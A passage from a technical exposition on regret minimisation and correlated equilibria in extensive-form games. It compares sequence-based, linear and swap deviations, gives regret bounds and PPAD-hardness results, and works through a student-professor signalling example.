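where $M$ is the largest number of terminal sequences that any player has. The earlier proof of a $\log T$ rate for triggers relied on formulas for the fixed point, and nobody knows similar ones for general linear maps. Pollatos and Marchesi instead use the recursive structure of realisation plans to show that a small relative change in the map moves the fixed point only a little.

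The factor $M^4$ is large even in small games. In the student game, with two players and four terminal sequences each, $n^2M^4$ is 1,024, compared with $|\Sigma|^2=25$ in the older bound. If we ignore constants, the new bound is smaller only after about 260,000 rounds. It also holds only when all players use the rule, whereas the $\sqrt T$ bound holds against any opponents.

### Changes of whole plans

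The strictest test allows every rule that assigns a new plan to each plan, which gives swap regret. In the running examples, it finds no more than the linear maps do:

| Deviations | Largest gain, four-round history | Largest gain, one student cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 5 | −4 |
| Coarse triggers | 5 | 0 |
| Blind counterfactual | 5 | 0 |
| One sequence as trigger | 4 | 0 |
| All linear maps | 9 | 6 |
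| All changes of whole plans | 9 | 6 |

In larger games the two can differ, and keeping swap regret low is then much harder. In 2024, Dagan and colleagues and, independently, Peng and Rubinstein gave learning rules whose swap regret against any opponent grows at most like

$$\frac{T \log\log(NT)}{\log T},$$

where $N$ is the number of plans. The huge number of plans barely matters, because it appears inside a double logarithm. The dependence on $T$ is the problem. For the player with 20 two-way decisions and about a million plans, the formula without its constant gives an average regret of 0.24 after a million rounds and 0.13 after a trillion. An average of 0.01 would take a number of rounds with more than 280 digits.

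Pollatos and Marchesi report that Daskalakis and colleagues proved a lower bound in 2024 for game trees: any learning rule can need more than polynomially many rounds to bring average swap regret down to one over a polynomial in the size of the game. This holds even when the opponent fixes all its moves in advance.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this by showing that any learning rule needs a number of rounds exponential in the dimension of the strategy set to guarantee an average swap regret of one over a polynomial. Its summary of results lists the impossibility for extensive-form games too. The result concerns a learner who faces an adversary, so it leaves open whether players could do better when they all use the same rule, and whether a computer that knows the whole game could find an equilibrium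 directly.

For direct computation, the relevant class of problems is PPAD, which contains search problems that always have a solution. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in PPAD, none of which has a known efficient algorithm. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games where each player picks a point in a high-dimensional cube and has a quadratic payoff.

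The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues uses a game in which player 1 chooses a point $x$ and player 2 chooses a point $y$. Player 1 wants to match $y$, and player 2 wants to match $f(x)$, where $f$ is a given function. Player 1's best response to the advice $x$ is the average of $y$ given that advice, and player 2's best response to the advice $y$ is the average of $f(x)$ given that advice. In equilibrium, every $x$ advised to player 1 is therefore an average of values of $f$ at advised points. They call such a collection of points a fixed set. If it has only one point, that point is a fixed point of $f$, which is hard to find.

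A larger fixed set can be easy to find. For $f(x)=1-x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the points 0 and 1 form a fixed set, although the fixed point is 1/2. In general, starting anywhere and applying $f$ about $1/\epsilon$ times gives a fixed set up to an error of $\epsilon$. The hardness result therefore covers only equilibria with at most polynomially many joint strategies and an error that is small relative to that limit. If the unproved PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, a similar result holds for games with ordinary linear payoffs on polytopes. Anagnostides and colleagues list the problem for game trees as open.

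Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, settle part of it. For any game tree with perfect recall and any number of players, finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium is no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find an extremely accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a problem in PPAD. Because the players randomise independently, it is also an approximate correlated equilibrium.
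2. Reduce it to a small number of joint plans without changing what any player could gain by any deviation.
3. Adjust the probabilities of these joint plans with a linear program until the equilibrium is exact.

The result uses at most $1+\sum_i d_i(d_i+1)$ joint plans, where $d_i$ is the total number of actions at player $i$'s information sets minus the number of those sets. In three-player Leduc poker this bound is about 58 million, while the total number of joint plans has thousands of digits.

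Cheval and colleagues also prove a matching hardness result for two players, but only if the equilibrium must use no more joint plans than a limit of about the square of the game's size. An algorithm that may return an equilibrium with more joint plans, perhaps in compressed form, could still be fast. As with the EFCE, finding an equilibrium with a high total payoff is harder than finding any equilibrium. Deciding whether some normal-form correlated equilibrium has a total payoff above a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. The same question is NP-complete for several weaker kinds of equilibrium.

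### Whether to stop at sequences

These results are a strong reason not to require low swap regret over whole plans in a large game, since no learning rule can guarantee it in a reasonable number of rounds. The choice between sequences and linear maps is less clear.

Tests based on sequences take less computation, because learners can do small calculations at each information set. Farina and Pipis's method has to find the nearest valid matrix after every round, and in three-player Leduc that matrix has about 59 million entries.

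The mediator is also easier to imagine if it gives advice only when a player needs it, since a mediator who answers a bad student's questions about good students seems artificial. This argument is convincing when there is a real mediator, who can refuse to answer, but weaker when players look back at their own play. The student chose the whole plan in every round, including the signal for the type that did not come up, and can compare it with what the professor did.

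A looser test also permits outcomes that are better for everyone. Let $\alpha_G$ and $\alpha_B$ be the probabilities that the professor accepts a good and a bad student. In a linear-deviation equilibrium of this game, a bad student can't gain by copying the good type, so $\alpha_B \ge \alpha_G$. The professor must also do at least as well as by rejecting everyone, which requires $2\alpha_G - 3\alpha_B \ge 0$. Both probabilities must therefore be 0, so the professor rejects all students, the student earns 0 and the professor earns 6. In the EFCE, the student earns 3.5 and the professor earns 6.5, because the professor can trust the signals. This trust is possible only because bad students don't use all the information they could have.

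A single player learning against unknown opponents gains nothing from that restraint unless the opponents respond to it. The student who stops at sequences earns 3.5 per round when 5 was available. An opponent who understands how the player learns may also take advantage. Farina and Pipis cite a result by Mansour and colleagues on Bayesian games, in which each player has a private type, as the student does. If a learner does not keep linear-swap regret low, a strategic opponent can earn more than by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner respond. For this player, the linear test is worth the computation in any game small enough for it. The regret of a sequence is the better standard for someone who is designing a mediator or whose game is too large for a full matrix.
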